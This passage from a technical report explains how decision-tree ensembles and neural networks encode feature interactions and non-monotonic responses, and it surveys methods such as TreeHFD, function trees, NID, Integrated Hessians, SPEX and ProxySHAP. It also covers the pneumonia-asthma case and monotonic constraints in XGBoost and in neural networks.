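For shallow trees, an analyst can recover the interactions by sorting the leaves according to which inputs their paths test. Leaves whose path tests only utilisation go into the main effect of utilisation, those whose path tests utilisation and history go into a table for that pair, and so on. Purification then moves any main effects out of the pair tables. Yang and colleagues do this without approximating the model, but they stop at trees of depth 3 because the tables for four or more inputs quickly become too large to process.

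Purification also needs to know how the inputs are distributed, and in practice an analyst has only a sample of cases. TreeHFD, an algorithm that Bénard published in 2025, estimates the functional ANOVA decomposition of an ensemble from such a sample, including when the inputs are correlated. It works as follows:

1. For each tree, collect all the thresholds for each input. If a tree splits income at three values and utilisation at two, income has four intervals and utilisation has three, and together they form a grid of 12 cells.
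2. List the sets of inputs that occur together on the tree's paths, by default only single inputs and pairs. Give each set a table with one unknown number per cell.
3. Choose the numbers by least squares, with two aims. The tables should add up to the tree's output for the cases in the sample, and each pair table should average zero along every row and column, weighted by how many cases fall in each cell.
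4. Add up the tables for the same inputs across all the trees.

Step 3 is manageable because a shallow tree involves only a few inputs. Computing time grows linearly with the number of cases but exponentially with tree depth, so for deep forests the algorithm ignores splits below a chosen level. Some grid cells contain no cases, and TreeHFD fills them with the value of a neighbouring cell.

Bénard first tested the algorithm on a formula with a known decomposition:

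y = sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + noise

Bénard trained XGBoost with 100 trees on 5,000 cases and compared the main effects and interactions it recovered with the true ones. The six inputs were all correlated with each other at 0.5, and the last two had no effect. The mean squared error was at most 0.02 for each main effect and 0.04 for each of the two interactions. With a random forest, the errors for the interactions rose to 0.10 and 0.29. Bénard finds this unsurprising because forests choose their splits one input at a time. Limiting XGBoost to a depth of 1, which rules out interactions, raised the total error from 0.20 to 1.49.

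He then applied TreeHFD to XGBoost models for nine public data sets. Main effects and pairwise interactions together reproduced the models' outputs with an error of 0.1% to 3% of their variance. For California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude accounted for 4% of the variance. TreeSHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the inputs and pairs of inputs, gave 16% for the same interaction because it counts part of the two main effects as interaction. Estimates of an interaction's strength in a trained model can therefore differ by a factor of four, depending on the method.

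TreeHFD describes a model whether or not the model predicts well. On the nutrition data set, one of nine, the XGBoost model explained only 20% of the variance in the real outcomes. TreeHFD still reproduced that model's output, including any noise the model had learned, almost as well as it reproduced the other models' outputs.

### Function trees

In 2024 Friedman proposed a different method, which also works for models not made of trees. The analyst runs the model on many cases, records its outputs, and fits a function tree to them. Each node in a function tree holds a curve for one input, rather than a yes/no test, and contributes that curve multiplied by all the curves on the way back to the root. A path through nodes for income, age and debt therefore contributes a product of three curves.

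The algorithm starts with a constant. At each step it multiplies an existing product by a new curve in one input, choosing the product, input and curve that reduce the error most. It then refits all the earlier curves, and it stops when the error on separate data no longer improves. For an example with 30 inputs, Friedman estimates that searching all interactions up to order four by the standard method would take about 36 days on a laptop. Building the function tree took 14.5 seconds, and the search took half a second after he had screened out inputs that were little involved in interactions.

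Friedman tested the approach on simulated data with known two-way and three-way interactions. A function tree reproduced about 98% of the variance in the output of an XGBoost model and more than 99% for a random forest. The XGBoost model closely matched the true formula, while the forest understated one three-way interaction and contained several spurious ones. When he replaced the numerical outcome with a yes/no outcome, the XGBoost model contained all the true effects but also several false three-way interactions about as strong as one of the real ones. Credit models may have the same problem, because their outcomes are nearly always yes/no.

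A function tree only approximates the model, so the error could hide a small interaction. TreeHFD avoids some of that error by using the ensemble's own thresholds, but it needs access to the trees, which commercial software does not always provide.

### How much lies in main effects and pairs

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate check with a method that needs only a model's outputs. Across six data sets, main effects, plus pairwise interactions in four of them, reproduced 85% to 92% of the variance in XGBoost models' output. This looks much worse than Bénard's 97% or more. For house prices, which both studies used, the figure is 86%, compared with about 99% for Bénard.

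Most of the gap probably comes from the method. Ferrere and colleagues approximate each part with smooth polynomials, which fit the step-shaped output of trees badly. They also tested the method on explainable boosting machines, which are boosted models limited to main effects and pairwise interactions. For house prices, it reproduced only 89% of such a model's output, even though the model had no higher-order interactions. A shortfall of 14% for XGBoost is therefore weak evidence that XGBoost learned higher-order interactions.

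Together, the two studies suggest that boosted trees trained on ordinary tabular data consist mostly of main effects and pairwise interactions, even when their depth allows interactions among six variables. In Bénard's models for power-plant output and for superconductors, each pair accounted for less than 1% of the variance.

There are exceptions. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) decomposed a random forest's prediction of one person's income category and found that it relied on interactions of very high order. Some real relationships also involve interactions among more than two variables. Friedman fitted function trees to measurements of how long a graphics chip takes to multiply matrices under different settings, and found a large four-way interaction in which the time rose sharply when two settings were at their highest values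 and two others at their lowest. Excluding this interaction made the predictions clearly worse.

For bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., Friedman found that three-way interactions, such as the one between hour, day of the week and whether it is a working day, reliably improved predictions. In Bénard's XGBoost model of the same rentals, main effects and two-way interactions accounted for all but 3% of the model's variance. The two findings are compatible because an interaction can be real but small on average.

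Even a small share of missed variance can also matter for a single case. If main effects and pairwise interactions miss 3% of the variance in the predictions, the typical error is the square root of 0.03, or about 17% of the predictions' standard deviation. An error of that size hardly matters in a general description of the model, but for an applicant just below the cut-off it could be the difference between approval and refusal, and an explanation limited to main effects and pairs would omit the reason.

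### Limiting which inputs may interact

A developer can also control interactions before training. Limiting tree depth to 2 rules out interactions among more than two inputs, but the algorithm still chooses the pairs. With interaction constraints, which XGBoost and some similar programs offer, the developer lists groups of inputs that may share a path. *Feature Interactions in XGBoost* (2020) describes the basic rule: once a tree has split on an input, the next split may use only inputs from the same group. With the groups {utilisation, history} and {income, debt, age}, no path can combine utilisation with income, but both can still affect the prediction through different trees.

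Constraints also allow deeper trees without higher-order interactions. If the developer lists every pair of inputs as its own group, a tree of depth 5 can test utilisation three times and history twice. This captures the shape of their joint effect in more detail and never involves a third input. In a tree of depth 2, the algorithm may use the second split to fit the curve of a single input and miss an interaction, though Hu and colleagues consider this unlikely in their experience.

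The developer has to decide which groups of features may interact. Hu and colleagues, who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, first fit a model with main effects only and rank all pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors. They then train XGBoost, allowing only the top pairs to interact, sort its leaves into main effects and pairs, and purify the result. They choose the number of pairs by tuning.

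When allowed groups overlap, the program has to check each new input against all the inputs already on the path. Suppose the allowed pairs are {utilisation, history} and {history, enquiries}. If the program checked each new split only against the one before it, a path could go from utilisation to history to enquiries and create a three-way interaction that neither pair permits. Hu and colleagues warn that XGBoost's documentation of the feature is misleading, so a developer who has promised a reviewer that a model contains only certain pairs should confirm this by listing the inputs on every path of the trained model.

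## How neural networks produce interactions

A neural network can create an interaction in a single hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), adds a constant called the bias to a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero.

### One hidden unit

For k inputs that are each 0 or 1, take the unit

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

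If all k inputs are 1, the sum is k and the unit outputs 1. If any input is 0, the sum is at most k − 1 and the unit outputs 0. The unit's output is therefore the product of all k inputs, which is a k-way interaction. The unit has only k + 1 parameters (k weights and a bias), or 11 for a ten-way interaction.

Five such units reproduce the loan model with interactions exactly:

z = −2 + 1.0 ReLU(A) + 0.8 ReLU(B) + 0.5 ReLU(C) + 1.2 ReLU(A + B − 1) − 2.5 ReLU(A + B + C − 2)

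Two units can also represent exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With one input on, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. With both on, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. The negative weight is essential because a network with only non-negative weights is monotonic, and exclusive-or is not.

The bias determines which interactions a unit contains. ReLU(A + B + C − 2) equals the three-way product ABC. With a bias of −1, the unit equals AB + AC + BC − ABC, which has three pairwise interactions and a negative three-way one. With a bias of 0, it equals A + B + C and contains no interaction, because the sum is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

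Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* that inputs can interact only if they all feed into some common hidden unit, directly or through earlier layers. If each input has its own network and the model adds up the outputs, as in a neural additive model, there are no interactions. In an ordinary network, nearly all weights are non-zero, so every input reaches every unit and this condition rules out no interactions.

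### Why the interactions are spread over many weights

A trained network rarely has a separate unit for each interaction. Training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them in small steps, so several units usually end up representing parts of the same interaction. The training objective does not favour one unit per interaction, since many sets of weights give identical predictions. For example, replacing one unit with two copies that each have half its outgoing weight leaves the predictions unchanged.

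Later layers mix these shares again, and an interaction in one layer can disappear in the next. For example, if s is a weighted sum of two inputs, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) each contain an interaction between the inputs, but ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) always equals s, which is additive. The networks that Tsang and colleagues trained on ten inputs had four hidden layers and more than 22,000 weights, and one cannot tell from any single weight whether an interaction remains at the output.

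### Steep slopes instead of jumps

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat or sloping pieces that join at their edges, so its output has no jumps. Hall, Ambati and Phan list non-continuous functions among those that machine learning produces, which is true of decision trees but not of ordinary neural networks.

The slopes can still be very steep. Two hidden units can imitate the tree that lowers predicted default risk from 30% to 20% at an income of 40,000:

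risk = 0.30 − 0.001 ReLU(income − 40,000) + 0.001 ReLU(income − 40,100)

The risk is 30% up to 40,000, 25% at 40,050 and 20% from 40,100. Larger weights would make the drop narrower. Slopes also multiply from layer to layer, so three layers that each magnify a change tenfold together magnify it a thousandfold. Tsang and colleagues show that multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding the products gives an upper limit on the steepness.

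An applicant may find it hard to tell a steep slope from a jump. Like a jump, the slope can depend on other inputs. If a hidden unit combines income with card utilisation, the drop can begin at an income of 40,000 for one applicant and 55,000 for another. A tree's thresholds, by contrast, usually stay fixed within each branch.

### Reading interactions from the weights

Tsang and colleagues proposed Neural Interaction Detection (NID) in 2017 as a way to find interactions without running the network on many inputs. It scores a set of inputs at each unit in the first hidden layer by multiplying two numbers:

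- the smallest absolute weight that the unit gives to any input in the set
- the unit's influence on the output, measured by multiplying and adding the absolute weights of all later layers

The scores are then summed over the units. Suppose a unit has an influence of 1 and weights of 3 on A, 2 on B and 0.1 on C. It adds 2 to the score of the pair AB but only 0.1 to that of the triple ABC.

The smallest weight matters most because an input with almost no weight can hardly take part in an interaction. For a two-input unit without a bias, Tsang and colleagues calculated that the interaction term in the best quadratic approximation equals the smaller weight times a factor between 0.60 and 0.75. With weights of 3 and 2, the term is 1.37. Raising the larger weight to 30 increases it only to 1.50.

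At each unit, NID considers the two inputs with the largest weights, then the top three, and so on, instead of checking every subset. With 20 inputs, this gives at most 19 candidates per unit instead of about a million. The analyst decides how many of the top candidates to keep by adding them one by one to an additive model until that model predicts as well as the full network.

The researchers tested NID on data from ten formulas with known interactions. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an interacting pair of variables above a non-interacting pair, where guessing would score 0.5. NID averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower tree-based method, and 0.76 for Friedman and Popescu's statistic.

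They also tried giving each input its own small side network, so that the main network would not have to represent main effects. This removed some spurious interactions but made the model miss a real one among three inputs, because three separate curves could approximate it well. The score on the formula containing that interaction fell from 0.98 to 0.70. The interactions a network contains therefore depend partly on its design, even with the same data.

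On real data, a few interactions closed almost the whole gap between an additive model and the full network:

| Data | Inputs | Interactions added | Average order | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 98.8% |
| Higgs boson detection | 30 | 11 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Letter recognition | 16 | 1 | 16 | 101.1% |

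The orders in this table are probably too high. NID often reports several linked pairwise interactions, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, as one three-way interaction. Each added component can also represent any lower-order interaction among its inputs. The 4.7 for bicycle rentals therefore does not mean that the predictions need five-way interactions, and it does not contradict Bénard's result for the same rentals.

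Another weakness of NID is that its formula ignores the bias. It gives ReLU(A + B + C) and ReLU(A + B + C − 2) the same score for ABC, although only the second contains an interaction when the inputs are 0 or 1. The method also covers only where interactions start in the first layer, and it applies only to plain feedforward networks, not to the attention layers in language models.

### Second derivatives

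Another approach is to calculate the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the slope for one input changes with another input.

In a ReLU network, the mixed second derivative with respect to two inputs is zero almost everywhere, even when the inputs interact. For example, the slope of ReLU(A + B − 1) with respect to A is 0 when A + B is below 1 and 1 when it is above. The slope changes only on the line A + B = 1, so a mixed derivative calculated at any other point does not detect the interaction.

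Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, solve this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

The larger β is, the closer the curve is to ReLU. With β = 10, the two differ by at most 0.07 at each unit, and the network needs no retraining. A smaller β makes the calculation faster but changes the model more.

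Integrated Hessians measures interactions by adding up second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline case to the case being explained. It extends Integrated Gradients, which calculates each input's attribution by adding up the prediction's slopes with respect to that input along the same path. Integrated Hessians applies this calculation to the attributions themselves, to find how much of one input's attribution comes from another input. The results for all pairs, together with the remaining main effects, add up to the difference between the predictions for the two cases.

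Exclusive-or shows why it matters to measure interactions along the path from a baseline to the input, and not only at the input. The output is 0 when both inputs are off and when both are on. With "both off" as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these two cases identical attributions. Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction when both are on, because each input would raise the output by itself but together their effects cancel. If the network's output levels off around each of the four input combinations, the second derivative at those points is zero and can't be used to detect the interaction.

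Janizek and colleagues also compared how two models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler network rated it negative with 97.6%. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the simpler network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

In a simulation with ten inputs and 20 interacting pairs, Integrated Hessians identified the strongest interactions faster than NID. Only a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory, performed comparably, but it would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 cases with 500 inputs. However, Integrated Hessians covers only pairs, and its results depend on the baseline.

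Both methods need access to the inside of the network. The newer methods for language models, described below, need only its outputs.

### Which interactions networks learn first

A network may be able to represent an interaction and still fail to learn it. *The staircase property* (2021) tests this with inputs coded as −1 or +1. A staircase function adds one input at each step:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

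The researchers trained the same network, with the same settings, separately on a staircase function and on its last term alone. The network learned the staircase by starting with the simple terms and building up to the complex ones, but it never did noticeably better than guessing when trained on the last term alone.

The last term is a parity, meaning that its sign depends only on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the result, so small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement in a network trained on this term alone. In the staircase, x₁ is useful by itself, and once some units respond to x₁, making them respond to x₂ as well improves the predictions further. Tree algorithms also have trouble with inputs that matter only in combination.

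*The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few inputs efficiently by ordinary training. The condition is that the function's terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input.

Most interactions in a credit model are probably easier to learn than a parity. Rewriting the loan model's ABC term with a, b and c coded as −1 or +1 gives

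ABC = (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc) / 8

A network can learn an interaction by starting with the single inputs and building up to it, provided the function it is learning also contains the simpler terms at each step. It is most likely to miss interactions like exclusive-or, in which neither input helps predict the output without the other.

### Interactions that depend on context

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies how many other inputs have to be present for a pair to interact. The researchers mask part of an input, for example by replacing patches of an image with an average value, and calculate the difference of differences for two of the remaining patches. They repeat this with different sets of other patches visible and average the results for each number of other visible patches, which they call the order of the interaction. Order usually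 means the number of inputs that interact, which is always two in their measurements.

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) found that networks had strong interactions when few or nearly all other inputs were visible, but weak ones in between. An extended version, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in transformers for images and text and in networks for 3D shapes.

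The researchers' explanation is that medium-sized contexts vary the most. With 20 other patches available, there are 190 ways to show two of them, 190 ways to show 18, and 184,756 ways to show ten. Training signals from so many contexts conflict, which makes interactions in medium-sized contexts harder to learn. The researchers prove this for a simplified account of training, and the predicted curve closely matches the measured one.

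However, part of the dip may come from the measure itself. Each score is an average over contexts, so positive and negative interactions cancel, as they nearly do for utilisation and credit history in the loan model. A low score for medium-sized contexts could mean the interactions there are weak, or that they are strong but vary in sign.

The group also changed the training objective to favour either small or large contexts. Networks trained to favour small contexts generalised better to new data and were harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, while those trained to favour large contexts fitted the training data better but generalised worse.

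### How few interactions matter

Several recent papers report that a small share of the possible interactions accounts for most of a language model's output on a given prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calculates the interactions among a prompt's parts and keeps only the strongest 3% or 5%. These reproduce the model's output with little error for every way of masking the prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) checks several models on 20 sampled inputs and finds the same pattern.

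*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee this. Interactions among very many inputs must be negligible, and the average output must fall steadily, but not too fast, as more of the prompt is masked. These assumptions about the model are plausible for many prompts, but they do not follow from how networks work.

A percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and 3% of them is about 31. For 20 inputs, 3% is about 31,000, far too many for anyone to read. Checking every mask is possible only for short inputs, so these results cannot simply be extended to a prompt of 1,000 words.

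### SPEX: finding interactions among hundreds of words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents Spectral Explainer (SPEX), a method for longer inputs. In the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. SPEX identified the pair as a double negative.

SPEX masks words in many patterns and records the model's output for each, such as the log-odds that a review is positive. It then writes the output as a sum with one coefficient for each set of words. The coefficient is added if an even number of the set's words are visible and subtracted if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform for on/off inputs. It is also the functional ANOVA decomposition of the output when each word is visible half the time, independently of the others.

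A 300-word review has 2^300 coefficients, so SPEX cannot calculate them one by one. It assumes that only a few are large, and searches for them as follows:

1. Choose masking patterns so that a transform of the outputs sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, each of which contains the sum of many coefficients. Do this with three different sortings. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
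2. Repeat each set of patterns with a fixed group of words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. This changes the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
3. Read the sequence of sign changes in each bin as a code for the set of words. SPEX uses an error-correcting code from digital communications, so it can identify the set even if noise has changed some of the signs.
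4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other bins that contain it. This can leave a single large coefficient in a bin that had two, so repeat until nothing new appears.

For a 300-word review, this takes about 35,000 runs of the model at the main setting. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output over 10,000 random masks that an explanation reproduces. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which fits a weighted sum of single words, on movie reviews rated by DistilBERT:

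| Words in the review | Terms found by SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 512–1,023 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews is unsurprising because a review of 11 words has only 2,048 possible masks, fewer than the number of runs. For the longest reviews, SPEX fails to reproduce 29% of the variation, which could come partly from many weak interactions or some high-order ones.

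R² was lower for a small Llama model that answered questions about texts. With 64 to 127 sentences as inputs, it was 0.63 for SPEX and 0.53 for LIME. With 512 to 1,023 words from another data set, it was 0.55 for SPEX and 0.46 for LIME.

Most of the interactions that SPEX found involved fewer than five words, but the researchers set its error-correcting code for sets of up to about five, which weakens the evidence that larger interactions are rare. The test masks also hide about half the words on average, so R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to heavily masked text. A user who wants to know what would happen if one word changed needs an explanation that is accurate for text close to the original.

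Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate why GPT-4o mini fails a variant of the trolley problem. In this variant, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle, which suggests that the model was answering that puzzle instead of the variant.

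On questions that require facts from several sentences, SPEX's strongest interactions matched the sentences marked by human annotators more closely than other interaction methods' strongest interactions did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only which text was relevant, not which pieces have to be combined, so the match cannot confirm the interactions themselves. The paper also points out that the researchers tested SPEX on only a handful of data sets.

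### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP: trees that imitate the network

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes too much compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using a pattern in SPEX's results. When an interaction among several words was one of the strongest, more than 80% of the smaller interactions formed by dropping one word were also among the strongest. This figure comes from 20 examples from two tasks, with DistilBERT and an image-captioning model, so it may not hold for large text generators.

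Boosted trees learn such hierarchies well. ProxySPEX masks the input at random, records the network's outputs, and trains boosted trees to predict them from the masks. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs of the network, and its explanations were 15% to 25% more faithful than a weighted sum of single words.

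ProxySPEX works badly if the hierarchy is missing. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten five-way interactions with no lower-order terms, and the trees did not learn it well. The method is therefore likely to miss interactions that lack lower-order terms, although networks also have difficulty learning these.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other problems. The time needed to extract ProxySPEX's coefficients grows exponentially with tree depth, and the results describe the trees, not the network they imitate. ProxySHAP, the paper's successor to ProxySPEX, extracts interactions from deep trees faster. It can also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result.

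Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Some tests gave it an advantage because the model being explained was itself made of boosted trees, but it also had lower errors on language models, image models and other networks.

The correction for the trees' errors becomes unreliable as the number of inputs or the order increases. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, and otherwise advise far more than n^(k−1) runs for n inputs and interactions of order k. Three-way interactions would need far more than 10,000 runs for 100 words, and far more than a million for 1,000 words. A credit model with 20 inputs is small enough for the correction, but an explanation of a long prompt has to rely on the trees alone.

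## Responses that change direction, and constraints that prevent them

Hall, Ambati and Phan named interactions as one main difference between machine learning and linear models. The second they named is that a machine-learned prediction can rise and then fall as one input increases, unless the developer adds a constraint.

### Holding the other inputs fixed

XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of the program's documentation, gives the usual definition. A response function f is increasing in an input if, for any two values x ≤ x′ of that input,

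f(x, others) ≤ f(x′, others)

whatever the values of the other inputs, as long as they are the same on both sides. For a decreasing function, the inequality is reversed.

An input can raise a model's prediction on average and still lower it in some cases. In the three-input loan model, high utilisation raises the log-odds of default by about 1 on average but lowers them by 0.3 for applicants with a short history and a recent enquiry, so the model is not monotonic in utilisation. It is not monotonic in the other two inputs either. For an applicant who already has the other two flags, a short history lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and a recent enquiry lowers them by 2.0.

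### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

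*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

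The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing the asthma coefficient. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

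Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets, which had 46 inputs and covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. They trained an additive model with ten pairwise interactions. A doctor can view each part of the model as a graph and edit it. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model had learned the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

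### Other sources of reversals

The effect of asthma is in the wrong direction, but it does not change direction, because asthma is a yes/no input. Some curves in the same model do change direction, for several different reasons.

Some changes of direction are real. For example, predicted risk is low at body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range, and much higher above 40.5°C. In credit, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* mentions age as an input that often has a U-shaped effect.

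Other changes in direction probably come from sparse data. Predicted risk appears to fall after age 100, but the data contain very few patients over 95, and the error bars are wide enough to be consistent with a flat line. Caruana and colleagues think mild overfitting is the likely cause, although they also mention that people who live that long may be unusually resilient.

The way a hospital records data can also distort a curve. In this dataset, 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's curve across that range is based on no data.

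An interaction can also produce a reversal, as in the loan model. In the pneumonia model, the joint term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest cancer patients and falls with age, but it rises with age for patients without cancer. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers. The model adds the joint term to a main effect of age that rises by about 0.6 in log-odds, so the total predicted risk for cancer patients may not fall with age even though the joint term does.

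It can be hard to tell these causes apart. The model has small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. The one at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, but Caruana and colleagues say that such details could also come from overfitting or from correlations and interactions with other variables, including unmeasured ones. They suggest retraining on other samples to see whether a jump persists, which would help detect overfitting but not the other causes.

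### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for treatment effects in the shapes of such curves. Suppose risk without treatment rises steadily with the level of a substance in the blood, and treatment lowers that risk to a constant level. If doctors start treatment only at a round number that is too high, untreated patients just below it have a high risk, and risk drops suddenly at the threshold. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop is gradual and the curve has a hump.

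The researchers fitted additive models made of boosted trees. In the pneumonia data, mortality risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. Risk rose rapidly as blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, increased from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80 mg/dL. Patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, had a lower predicted risk than patients with less severe kidney problems.

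They then compared three intensive care data sets from one hospital, which together span about three decades and each contain between 24,509 and 76,540 hospital stays. Some jumps shrank over time, including those at ages 50, 55 and 60, but a jump at 80 remained. Other reversals persisted. Risk rises on both sides of the healthy range for blood sodium, which is 135 to 145 mEq/L, but in all three data sets risk started to fall again at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest data, risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that.

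Treatment records support the explanation. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above 150, and continuous dialysis use rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. But the data are observational, and the researchers note that only prospective studies could establish the cause. Their model also has no interactions, so each curve is an average over patients who may respond differently. In the pneumonia data, for example, risk rose more abruptly with urea nitrogen for men than for women.

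The shape of a curve can suggest its cause. A valley usually marks a healthy range, while a hump in the middle often suggests an effect of treatment, so the researchers' automatic search for reversals looks only for humps. Creatinine in the pneumonia data has both, with a valley around 1 mg/dL and a hump around 3.5. Reading shapes this way is a rule of thumb for medical risks and may not work for loans.

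### When a reversal is an error

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) writes that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, and under that care patients with asthma die less often. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care, which the data do not show.

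A reversal can also be useful. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that if dialysis lowers the risk of the sickest kidney patients below that of moderately ill ones, more of the moderately ill might benefit from it. That would need testing, since dialysis could affect them differently.

When a model learns from a handful of patients that risk falls after age 100, that pattern is an error for both the insurer and the hospital, because it is unlikely to recur in new data.

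### Constraints in boosted trees

A developer who knows which direction an effect should have can enforce it during training. Suppose that predicted default risk must never fall as card utilisation rises. XGBoost and LightGBM, another widely used boosting program, enforce this while they build each tree:

1. For each possible split on utilisation, calculate the values that the two branches would get. Reject the split if the high-utilisation branch would get the lower value.
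2. After accepting a split, set a bound between the two values, for example at their midpoint. No later leaf on the low-utilisation branch may go above it, and no later leaf on the other branch may go below it.
3. Pass these bounds down to all later splits, including splits on unconstrained inputs such as income.
4. Add up the trees. If no tree falls as utilisation rises, neither does their sum.

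Step 1 alone would not enforce the constraint, because a later split on income could give a leaf on the low-utilisation branch a higher value than the leaf for the same income on the high-utilisation branch.

The midpoint rule guarantees monotonicity but is stricter than necessary. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows this with an example. The first split gives values of 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so the rule limits everything on the left to their midpoint, 0.45. A second split, on another input, divides the right side into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. A group on the left has a true value of 0.7, and its counterpart on the right is the leaf of 0.8. Giving this group a value of 0.7 would preserve monotonicity, but the midpoint rule allows only 0.45. A looser rule uses the lowest value on the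 right as the limit and allows 0.5. An exact rule compares only leaves that can share the same values of the other inputs, and allows 0.7.

The exact rule takes longer to compute, up to twice as long in the worst cases. Auguste and colleagues found that the looser rule did almost as well if they also discouraged constrained splits near the top of a tree, where each one limits many later leaves. On US census data, this combination reduced prediction error by as much as 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later, compared with LightGBM as it was in 2020.

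Constraints can also make trees too shallow. XGBoost's faster training methods consider only a limited number of thresholds, and if the constraint rules out all of them, the branch stops growing. The documentation recommends allowing more thresholds.

### Constraints in neural networks

The simplest way to make a network increasing is to allow only non-negative weights, since every unit's output then rises or stays level as its inputs rise. To give an input a decreasing effect, the developer reverses its sign.

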